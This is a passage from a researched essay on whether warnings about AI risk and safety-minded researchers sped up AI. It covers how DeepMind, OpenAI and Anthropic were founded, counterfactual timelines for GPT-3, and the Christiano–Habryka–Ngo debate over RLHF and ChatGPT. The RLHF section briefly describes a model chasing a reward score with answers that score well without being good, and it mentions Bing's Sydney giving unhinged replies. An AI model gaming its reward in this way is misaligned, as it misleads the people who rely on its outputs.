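Her decision depends on the difference between *r* and *o*, not on how dangerous AI is overall. Warnings that sound equally frightening can therefore have opposite effects on her. The table gives some invented examples in which she has a 30 percent chance of getting there first:

| What she believes | r | o | Entry lowers the risk if competition adds less than |
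|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is a little careless, but she would be less so | 20% | 10% | 3 points |
| The leading lab is reckless | 40% | 10% | 9 points |
| Nobody can control AI yet, whoever builds it | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The belief in the last row is the most frightening, but it gives her no reason to start a lab. It is close to what Soares asked people to accept in *Request*. Altman's email is closer to the other rows, because he wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first. Musk's complaint about DeepMind was also about the people in charge. Warnings about reckless companies or villains are thus more likely to lead people to start competing labs than warnings about the technology itself. Even a warning about the technology can do this if the listener privately believes she is an exception.

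Founders are poor judges of *r* and *o*. Hassabis and his colleagues believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks, according to Metz and colleagues. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic believed much the same about themselves. Each group could think the others were more dangerous, but at most one could have been right that it was the safest.

They may also have underestimated *a*. Hassabis had hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best AI researchers into a single team, so that nobody would need to race. In August 2015 Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, where he and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. Seven years later, according to Mallaby, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic,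 a company founded to be more careful, was about to release something similar.

A lab that competes for the sake of safety also comes to treat staying ahead as part of safety. In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". The first item was to have the best AI results each year, and the others were more chips, more staff and an overwhelming hardware advantage. No item concerned safety research. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit because of Google. Also that July, Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and suggested that the plans might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company.

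The founders were willing to listen to more specific warnings, provided they could keep building. In January 2016 somebody wrote to Musk warning that OpenAI's plan to share its work openly might increase the risk to the world, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander on the subject. Sutskever replied within the hour that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. But he thought sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

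### Does asking people to stay out have the same effect?

These histories show that people who had heard warnings about AI went on to found labs, and in OpenAI's case the warnings were probably one of the reasons. They don't show that asking people to stay out of capabilities work leads them to found labs. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were already well established when Grace published her essay in December 2022 and Soares published his request a few months later. Musk and Sutskever founded their newest labs after Grace's essay appeared, but they have publicly attributed those decisions to distrust of existing labs, not to requests to stay away.

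The founders encountered earlier forms of discouragement. Legg knew that the Singularity Institute considered ordinary AGI projects too dangerous, and Altman had at least considered whether AI could be stopped. Neither was deterred, but discouragement backfires only if it leads someone to compete who would otherwise have stayed out, and none of these histories contains a clear example of that.

Altman's reasoning even suggests that requests might have helped if more people had heeded them. He wanted to build AI because he thought nobody could stop it. If many prominent researchers had publicly refused to work on AGI, he would have had less reason to believe that, much as a refusal in Grace's game gives other developers some reason to expect restraint. Their refusal might not have been enough, though, since Google would still have had its money and computers.

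Warnings could also have backfired less than the founders' own accounts suggest, because founders benefit from saying that they acted out of fear. A mission that persuades researchers to consider lower pay can save an employer a lot of money. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract top talent. The draft described the pay as low compared with what others would offer, and included the hope that the lab's goal would matter more to the best researchers. Two months later Brockman listed OpenAI's standard offer as a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. One candidate who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, was "very close to saying yes".

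The founders could have been sincerely afraid of AI and also have wanted to be rich, famous or first. Hinton, who later quit Google to warn about AI, was unusually frank about his motives. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research despite expecting governments to misuse it, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". If the founders felt similarly, many of them would have found some reason to build AI without being warned about it.

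Selection makes the cases look even more damning. Biographers write about the person who hears that AI is dangerous and starts a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, not the equally able person who hears the same thing and goes into vaccine research. If 2,000 people with the talent or money to start an AI company took the warnings seriously, and five of them founded labs while 200 decided to have nothing to do with AI, the histories of the period would be about the five.

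We should also expect many founders to have read the warnings, because Bostrom's book was well known in Silicon Valley by 2015. If 80 percent of the people in a position to start a lab had come across the argument, we should expect about 80 percent of founders to know it even if it influenced no one. To measure the influence, we would need to compare how often people founded labs after hearing the warnings with how often similar people did so without hearing them.

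A researcher could make a rough start on this question by using old conference records to draw a random sample of people who attended the Singularity Summits, which ran from 2006 to 2012, and counting how many later entered capabilities work, took up safety work or avoided AI altogether. People who attended ordinary machine learning conferences in the same years would make a tolerable comparison group. The comparison would be biased, because people who travel to a conference about superintelligence are already unusually interested in it, but it would at least include people who never became well known.

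The number of people quietly deterred matters because it takes many of them to offset one founder. Under the assumptions behind the earlier four-day estimate, losing one average researcher from a field of 1,000 delays dangerous AI by about nine hours, while a new lab that makes the field 1 percent faster brings it forward by about two weeks. About 40 people would therefore have to stay out to offset one such founder, or about 120 if only a third of the withdrawals lasted. If the lab made the field 10 percent faster, those numbers would rise to about 400 and 1,200, the latter being more than the entire field. This arithmetic supports the critics of the warnings, but it attributes the founder's whole effect to the warning and assumes that nobody else would have started a similar lab.

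## Would comparable labs have appeared anyway?

The estimate that about 40 people would have to stay out of AI to offset one founder assumes that nobody else would have started a similar lab. If Legg, Hassabis, Musk, Altman and Amodei had heard the same warnings and decided to stay out of AI, while Google, Facebook and the universities carried on as before, systems as capable as today's might have arrived at about the same time or later. Either way, less careful companies might have built them.

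The answer also depends on which milestone we ask about. Without these founders, the first large language models might have come several years later but dangerous AI only a few months later, because a field that starts late has better chips from the beginning and can catch up. The arrival of dangerous AI is the milestone that matters for safety, but the historical evidence covers only earlier systems.

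### Reasons to think little would have changed

Large companies wanted neural networks well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Hinton auctioned his start-up in December 2012, Google was bidding against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, according to 3M's blog Inside Angle. Of the four, only DeepMind had any connection with warnings about AI. Facebook set up a deep learning group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, to run it. By 2015 Andrew Ng was leading research at Baidu, and the company was so eager to win an image-recognition contest that it cheated, as The Conversation reported in *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*.

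Google was also interested in scale. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, recalls in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that he tempted Hinton with the chance to run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models.

By early 2020 Google was not far behind OpenAI. Its chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, used about a third as much training compute as GPT-3, which OpenAI published four months later, according to figures in Cottier (2022), *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of a project for the think tank Rethink Priorities. If Google's training compute had grown at the industry's usual four- to fivefold a year, it would have reached GPT-3's level around September 2020. This assumes that Google would have been willing to spend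 that much on a language model.

The price of training such a model was also falling fast. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, a copy that Meta released in May 2022. At that rate, the price halved every eight or nine months. Meta's core team had 11 people, and OpenAI's had 25. A company that thought the experiment too expensive in 2020 might therefore have tried it two years later. But the price might have fallen more slowly if OpenAI had never built GPT-3. Meta benefited from new chips that were up to six times as efficient, but also from methods and software that other developers had published in the meantime.

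### Reasons to think AI would have come later

Most of the companies hiring in 2013 wanted deep learning for their products. Bengio told MIT Technology Review that industry was interested in applying it to particular tasks, which was on the way towards AI but still far from it. He estimated that there were only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. A start-up with no product had gathered about a quarter of these experts to work on general AI. If DeepMind had never existed, Google or Facebook might have hired most of them, but they might have spent the next few years working on photo tagging and speech recognition instead.

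OpenAI depended on a small group of donors. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless, so they announced $1 billion. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise in donations. The donations therefore mattered most in the few years before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

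One of the largest donations to OpenAI came from Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the early work on AI safety. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI reports, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. According to the blogger Benjamin Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

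It is hard to say how much difference the grant made. It can't have caused OpenAI to exist, because OpenAI was already more than a year old. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one commenter says it is a misunderstanding to think OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy, and recalls Altman's attitude as roughly "no worries if not". But OpenAI was short of money soon afterwards. The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* reports Altman's testimony that the lab was running "on a shoestring", and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. The $30 million grant would therefore have mattered to the lab, even if Altman had been relaxed when he asked for it. Hoffman suggested that the grant also signaled to people who cared about safety that OpenAI was on their side. That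 could have helped it recruit, though nobody has measured the effect.

Anthropic also had early backers who feared AI. Besides the round Tallinn led, it received $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, lists these investments and adds that, from 2015, the movement's leaders invited the heads of AI labs to recruit at its conferences. He concludes that nobody has done more to accelerate AI than the people who warned about it. His list shows convincingly that worried people were involved, but he doesn't try to work out what Google or anybody else would have done without them.

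The best evidence for a delay is that the richest companies hesitated. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google's other AI teams already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. They seem not to have realized how useful such a model would be, or how predictably larger models would improve. Cottier thinks OpenAI built such a model before Google mainly because it was willing to spend the money.

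That insight soon seemed obvious. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern recalls that within about half a year of GPT-3's release, researchers were scrambling to explain how they had predicted it all along. So we should be a little suspicious of claims made in hindsight that large language models were bound to appear in 2020.

### How much time did the labs save?

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. He combined three estimates of the expected date:

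| Basis for the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for the most expensive models being well above average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher who had trained large models | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. This is only slightly better than a guess, though we can see where each number comes from and dispute it. Cottier got the second row by looking at a chart, and using that row alone would give two months, while using the first alone would give 25. Cottier thinks the interval should probably be wider.

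Cottier also guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. This estimate is more relevant to our question because it concerns what other companies would have done. But Cottier imagines a world without GPT-3 that still contains DeepMind, which wouldn't have existed if the safety-motivated founders had all stayed out. The trend in training compute has a similar problem. Nvidia's 2019 large language model was part of the competition that made GPT-3 look less surprising, and Nvidia had based it heavily on OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-2. Both estimates are therefore probably too low for a world without any of these labs.

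Nobody seems to have published a careful estimate for all the labs together. In online arguments, people who worry about AI have suggested anything from a few months to several decades, and one of them put the average at about five years. These are guesses, and the people making them rarely say whether they mean the first large language models or dangerous AI.

The difference could be large. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a history in which nobody worried about AI and none of these labs existed. Cloud companies quietly build the first large language models, which reach offices in 2025. Once companies notice that scaling works, they invest billions of dollars and catch up with our history within a couple of years, because they have the chips of 2027 rather than those of 2024. The essay says that none of this is evidence, but the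 mechanism is plausible.

A rough calculation suggests that better chips alone would not be enough to catch up. Suppose chips give 40 percent more computing power per dollar each year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year once a boom begins. A field that starts a year late gets 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar, which makes up for a little under three months of growth and leaves it about nine months behind. To recover the rest, companies would have to increase their spending faster than they actually did. Google could have afforded to, but it might not have had a rival threatening enough to make it do so.

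I think the labs brought forward the first large language models by several months to a few years, and dangerous AI by less. The evidence doesn't justify a narrower range.

### Would other companies have been less careful?

In the imagined history, customers complain about unreliable models, so companies sell "variance control" and hardly anyone talks about safety. Real companies without safety-motivated founders might have behaved this way, but the record of GPT-3 and its rivals shows less difference than one might expect.

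Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher, a better model, nine months sooner. Both labs seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. But other companies were secretive too. Before Meta released OPT-175B, developers had built nine models similar to GPT-3, and none of them made the model itself widely available. Baidu and Google had commercial reasons to keep their models private, which had some of the same effect as caution.

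Keeping a finished model secret is only one kind of care, however. A company that had never heard of the danger would probably have had no alignment researchers in 2017, and might have seen no reason to hire any until something went wrong. If the labs' absence had delayed AI by one year but most safety work by five, the extra year might not have made anyone safer. But academics and nonprofits were already working on the problem, and the donors who gave OpenAI $30 million could have given it to those groups instead.

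### What later entrants show

We can also look at how quickly companies copied the leaders. DeepMind finished training Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to release an equally good model, but spent very little of that time building it. Cottier puts the project at 78 days from start to finished model, with about four more months before the paper appeared, so Meta must have waited around 16 months before starting.

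Lack of money still kept many people from building models like GPT-3. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed, even though a cloud company gave it free computing power. Rethink Priorities is 85 percent confident that, for two years, only AI companies with more than $10 million, or their partners, built anything similar. But many companies have $10 million, and publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the strongest influence on companies' decisions to try building a similar model.

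ChatGPT gave companies a better reason to enter, because it showed that the public wanted the product. Musk's xAI, DeepSeek and the Chinese start-up Moonshot all began in 2023. xAI is a poor guide to what would have happened without safety-motivated founders, because Musk was one. DeepSeek is a better guide, since it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Tangermann writes in *Sam Altman Regrets Ditching Open Source* that in early 2025, less than two years after it began, DeepSeek showed that a newcomer could recreate something like OpenAI's best chatbots at a tiny fraction of the cost. Technology shares then lost about $1 trillion.

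So when a profitable gap opens today, somebody fills it within about two years, and often sooner. If the graduate decided against founding the next general-purpose AI lab, the world would probably still have about as many such labs in 2028.

But these entrants don't show that someone else would have started a comparable lab in 2015 if OpenAI hadn't existed. They could read OpenAI's papers, use free software for training large models, and see that customers would pay. Copying a company that has made billions of dollars is much easier than persuading an investor to back an idea that most scientists consider ridiculous.

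### OpenAI's plan to discourage competitors

OpenAI has also considered ways to discourage people from building AI, though for quite different reasons than Grace or Soares. On October 1, 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about a plan to release a small language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before the start-up Stability AI or anyone else did. He wrote that the release would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog.

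The argument is that if anyone could download a decent model for free, a start-up couldn't charge much for a similar one. Investors would expect less profit from the start-up and put their money elsewhere. OpenAI would lose little, because it could still charge for its better models.

This plan would have been an odd way to slow dangerous AI, because it would have deterred OpenAI's rivals without slowing OpenAI, and would have given everyone a model that only a handful of companies could have built two years earlier. Altman may also have chosen his words for his audience, since some board members worried about AI risk and might have welcomed fewer powerful models. But he was writing privately about what his company should do, so the email is decent evidence that he thought competitors were not inevitable and that a shortage of money could stop some of them.

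We can't tell whether he was right, because OpenAI didn't carry out the plan at the time. Meta and others released capable free models first. In January 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing its models, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority, as Willison also records. OpenAI released free language models that August. By then many others were available, and investors were still funding new labs.

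The email also raises the possibility that an established lab can keep others from getting funded. If so, OpenAI and DeepMind may have discouraged some founders who would have started similar labs had neither existed, which would make their own effect on the pace of AI smaller. But GPT-3's fame seems to have attracted far more competitors than any lab has scared off.

### Why the date of a refusal matters

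Refusing to build AI probably had more effect in 2014 than it has now. If Bengio was right that there were about 50 deep learning experts then, each was 2 percent of the field, compared with 0.1 percent in a field of 1,000 researchers. With the earlier assumptions that λ is 0.5 and that algorithms account for half of progress, losing one expert in 50 for three years would put the field about five and a half days behind, while losing one in 1,000 for that long would put it less than seven hours behind.

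Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of OpenAI's total donations, but it would be about 0.02 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic reportedly had on hand in 2026.

On the other hand, a young field has longer to recover from a loss. When companies began hiring away deep learning experts, Bengio planned to increase the number of graduate students he was training from 4 to 15. A field that fell five days behind in 2014 could have made up the loss many times over by now, but there is no time to make up even seven hours lost shortly before dangerous AI arrives. For an ordinary researcher, these two effects may roughly cancel.

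Founders and early funders who refuse are less likely to be replaced by someone else. In 2010 very few people would start or fund a company that aimed at general AI, and if those few had refused, there might have been no such company for years. Once ChatGPT had shown that such a company could make money, hundreds of people were willing. The people with the most power to slow AI by refusing therefore decided a decade before Grace and Soares published their requests.

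The graduate is deciding in a well-funded field with many employers, so this argument gives her little reason to think that refusing will matter much. Her refusal would matter more if the offer came from a small start-up whose approach to AI nobody else believed in, since DeepSeek and Meta don't copy an approach until they have seen it work.

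## Have safety-minded researchers inside the labs sped up AI?

Soares, Mowshowitz and 80,000 Hours would all accept the graduate turning down the offer to train larger models and joining the same lab's safety team, provided the job really is about safety. But several of the people who made language models powerful and popular described their work as safety research. If that work sped up AI, the usual exemption for safety jobs may cover some of the research that sped it up most.

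Richard Ngo (2026) argues at length in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, until the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. He worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he counts himself among those who were too deferential to powerful people there. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He objects that people who planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities often did the opposite, and that hardly any of their colleagues said so in public.

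### How RLHF works

Much of the dispute is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

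The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person will prefer. A lead of one point, for example, means a 73 percent chance.
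3. OpenAI adjusted the model from step 1 by trial and error so that its answers got higher scores. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from where it started, because a model that chases the score too hard can find answers that score well without being good.

This was cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

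### Safety researchers and the first chatbots

Paul Christiano began working on RLHF full-time at OpenAI in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he saw it as a first step. He expected it to fail once AI systems did things that people could not easily judge, and he wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge. Geoffrey Irving, who joined him in 2017, similarly planned to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

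These plans needed language models that could hold a conversation. According to Ngo, Dario Amodei used this as one of his main arguments for scaling up GPT-2 and then GPT-3. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo understands that Irving supported this strategy inside OpenAI and that Christiano opposed it. Irving later recalled that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 chips.

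Ngo withdrew one of his criticisms, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a 2020 paper on scaling laws. The paper showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. Readers had pointed out that OpenAI held it back for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as well as InstructGPT. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT in 2021. Ngo remembers him arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, which brought several safety-minded researchers onto the project. A researcher from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF. One reader of Ngo's essay, who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team,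 recalled telling the people involved that the safety argument was obviously a poor one.

DeepMind took little interest in GPT-1 or GPT-2. Its leaders thought an AI would need a real or simulated body to become generally intelligent. According to Mallaby's history, which Ngo quotes, Irving was decisive in changing their minds when he moved there from OpenAI and told his new colleagues they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected the method to fail, but said afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

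Anthropic's first paper was about training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, which the company called tackling alignment directly. Ngo finds this absurd because nobody had such an assistant yet, so Anthropic was inventing a more useful kind of AI in order to have something to align. Its next assistant used RLHF, like InstructGPT and Sparrow. By the end of 2022, three labs had built something like ChatGPT, and people who worried about AI had been deeply involved in each case.

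### What the InstructGPT result shows

The most striking evidence that RLHF made models more useful is that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Ngo uses this result against Christiano, who thinks that supervised fine-tuning alone would have done nearly as well. But Ngo wrongly adds, in brackets within the quotation, that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues were comparing InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, though the result also held when they gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. The mistake is easy to make, because they scored all their models by how often the contractors preferred them to a large supervised model. The result shows that all three steps together improved the model more, in these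 contractors' judgment, than a hundredfold increase in size. It can't show how much of that improvement came from imitation in the first step.

Comparisons between models of the same size are more helpful:

| What the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was up against | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
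| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |

The 73 percent figure is the relevant one for Ngo's argument. Both models had learned from the contractors' written answers, so the difference between them comes from the ranking and the reinforcement learning. This substantial improvement counts against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well.

The InstructGPT comparison is much weaker evidence about why ChatGPT succeeded. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the contractors who rated it. A separate group who had supplied no training data liked it about as much, which is reassuring, but Ngo accepts that the hundredfold figure might shrink a lot if the model had overfitted to its raters. Only 8.4 percent of the prompts were chat, and nearly half asked the model to generate text such as a story. The prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's service for developers, many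 of whom the company had picked from a waiting list. The comparison also didn't measure how many members of the public would have used a free chatbot trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests until OpenAI mixed some of the original kind of training back in, and even then it lagged on a few. RLHF made the model's existing abilities much easier to use, and therefore easier to sell, but it doesn't seem to have made the model more knowledgeable. If RLHF sped up dangerous AI, it probably did so mainly by attracting money and competitors.

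### Christiano's defence

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and two years after he left OpenAI. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to companies' profits so far, and that they would have developed it themselves once it did. Until then, he argued, they had other ways to fix the obvious faults in their models.

This is in some tension with Christiano's own account of the history. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, which was one of his reasons for doing the work. Companies might well have tried it eventually, but that could have taken them several years, and they would have started without his results.

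He also thinks his effect on timing was small. In a footnote he guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He estimates that his work, including his part in training early language models, contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress over that period, or a few days (0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days). An effect of that size would still be more than ten times that of an average researcher under the assumptions behind the earlier four-day estimate.

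His main reason for doing the work was that later safety research needed it. Researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by arguing about it, and the more ambitious methods that he and Irving had in mind use many of the same parts. An alignment community that avoided everything useful would also have little practical experience when it came to align a dangerous system. (He argued too that holding RLHF back would create an overhang.)

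One reader objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. This is a fair answer, but the same applies to capabilities. If having RLHF a few years early was valuable to safety researchers, it may also have helped OpenAI's sales.

Christiano thought the best argument that his work had not helped much was that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had underestimated how large a model they needed by a factor of about 100. By this argument, safety researchers could have left RLHF to somebody else, worked on problems that suited smaller models, and come back when the larger ones existed.

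### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF was unimportant. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He later cited an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

He didn't accept that others would soon have done the same. He wrote that nobody had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT in the year and a half between them. The gap was actually two and a half years. The only other lab he could think of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but it supports his argument, because Irving led that project too.

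Christiano answered that ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in much more than RLHF. The underlying model was much better, OpenAI had designed ChatGPT for conversation with the public, and anyone could try it. People had not noticed how good language models were getting, and he thought they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the shock forward by only a few months, though this assumes that GPT-4 would have reached the public in some convenient form.

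They tried to settle the question by comparing OpenAI's models. OpenAI had sold developers one version that imitated highly rated answers and a later version that also had reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, while a reader who had tried the earlier version and ChatGPT thought ChatGPT was much better at conversation. But OpenAI may have trained the later model on different data, and the earlier one had already learned from human ratings, so it is a poor guide to what models would have been like without human feedback.

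The other case was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which soon became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot without RLHF wasn't a viable product. His inference relied on Gwern's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, a guess that Ngo repeats as fact. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not.

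Christiano and Habryka disagreed, but their estimates of ChatGPT's effect are not enormously far apart. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a total he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that estimate. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

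These are guesses, but even a four-week speedup would be a lot for one technique. If losing one average researcher delays dangerous AI by about nine hours, about 75 people would have to stay out of capabilities work, with nobody replacing them, to offset those four weeks.

### The case against Anthropic's founders

Christiano thought a better argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train large language models in the first place. Critics of Anthropic make this argument against its founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-2 or GPT-3. When OpenAI was planning GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all of the company's new chips at once, while some of his colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps. His team then published results that showed competitors how well scaling worked, and some of its members later founded Anthropic, which competed with OpenAI. The critics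 think that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles, and that their safety research did not make up for it.

Amodei reasoned at the time that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that it would be ahead of less careful competitors and could use its lead to make the model safe. This works only if the competitors don't speed up when they find out. They did find out, and Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by six months.

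The founders have some good replies, though. Other OpenAI leaders had their own reasons to support what Amodei was doing: Sutskever wanted to scale up, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the boldest attempt available. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so even Ngo thinks Hao is wrong to argue that only OpenAI could have produced large language models on this scale. Google was also close behind OpenAI by early 2020. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months early, which is well short of a few years, although his estimate leaves out the effects of DeepMind and GPT-2.

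Anthropic also reportedly held back a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out, for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. The decision gained at most a few months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic team leaders who spoke up after Coxon resigned, replied to Ngo. He said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he would change course if Ngo could show those choices had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown it. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so almost any progress on alignment will help sell those products. The ways in which safety research helped companies therefore have to be weighed against the good the research did. Marks thinks, for example, that current systems are capable of causing far more havoc than they do. Ngo answered that many things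 had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck.

### What other safety researchers see as mistakes

Others in AI safety share Ngo and Habryka's worry. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked what big mistakes the field had made. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three complained that the safety community was too cosy with these companies. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Adam Gleave thought the community had quite possibly been harmful for the world.

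Jamie Bernardi partly disagreed. He thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made the public and policymakers pay attention to AI. Habryka counts the same event as weeks of lost time.

The most common complaint, from nine of the 17, was that the field had relied too much on abstract theory. Several wanted more experiments on real models. But RLHF came from the same wish to test ideas on real systems, so the remedy they favoured is also the one most likely to produce commercially useful results. Ajeya Cotra also criticised groups such as MIRI for being too secretive about their research, although they kept it secret partly to avoid helping AI developers.

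We shouldn't read much into the exact numbers. McLean counted only the views that people brought up themselves, so we don't know whether the other 12 agreed about the labs. He chose interviewees partly for variety, and nobody from MIRI was available. Ngo was one of the 17, so the interviews aren't entirely independent support for his case.

### Would employers have given the work to someone else?

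Whether safety researchers sped up AI depends a great deal on when they did the work. In 2017 few people outside safety circles wanted to work on RLHF, so OpenAI could not easily have given Christiano's project to somebody else, and might not have thought of doing so. Today every lab knows it needs this kind of work, and Marks says researchers with no particular interest in safety can take over the alignment work that goes into products. A safety researcher who refuses to do it now probably has about as little effect as anyone who turns down a job that many others could do.

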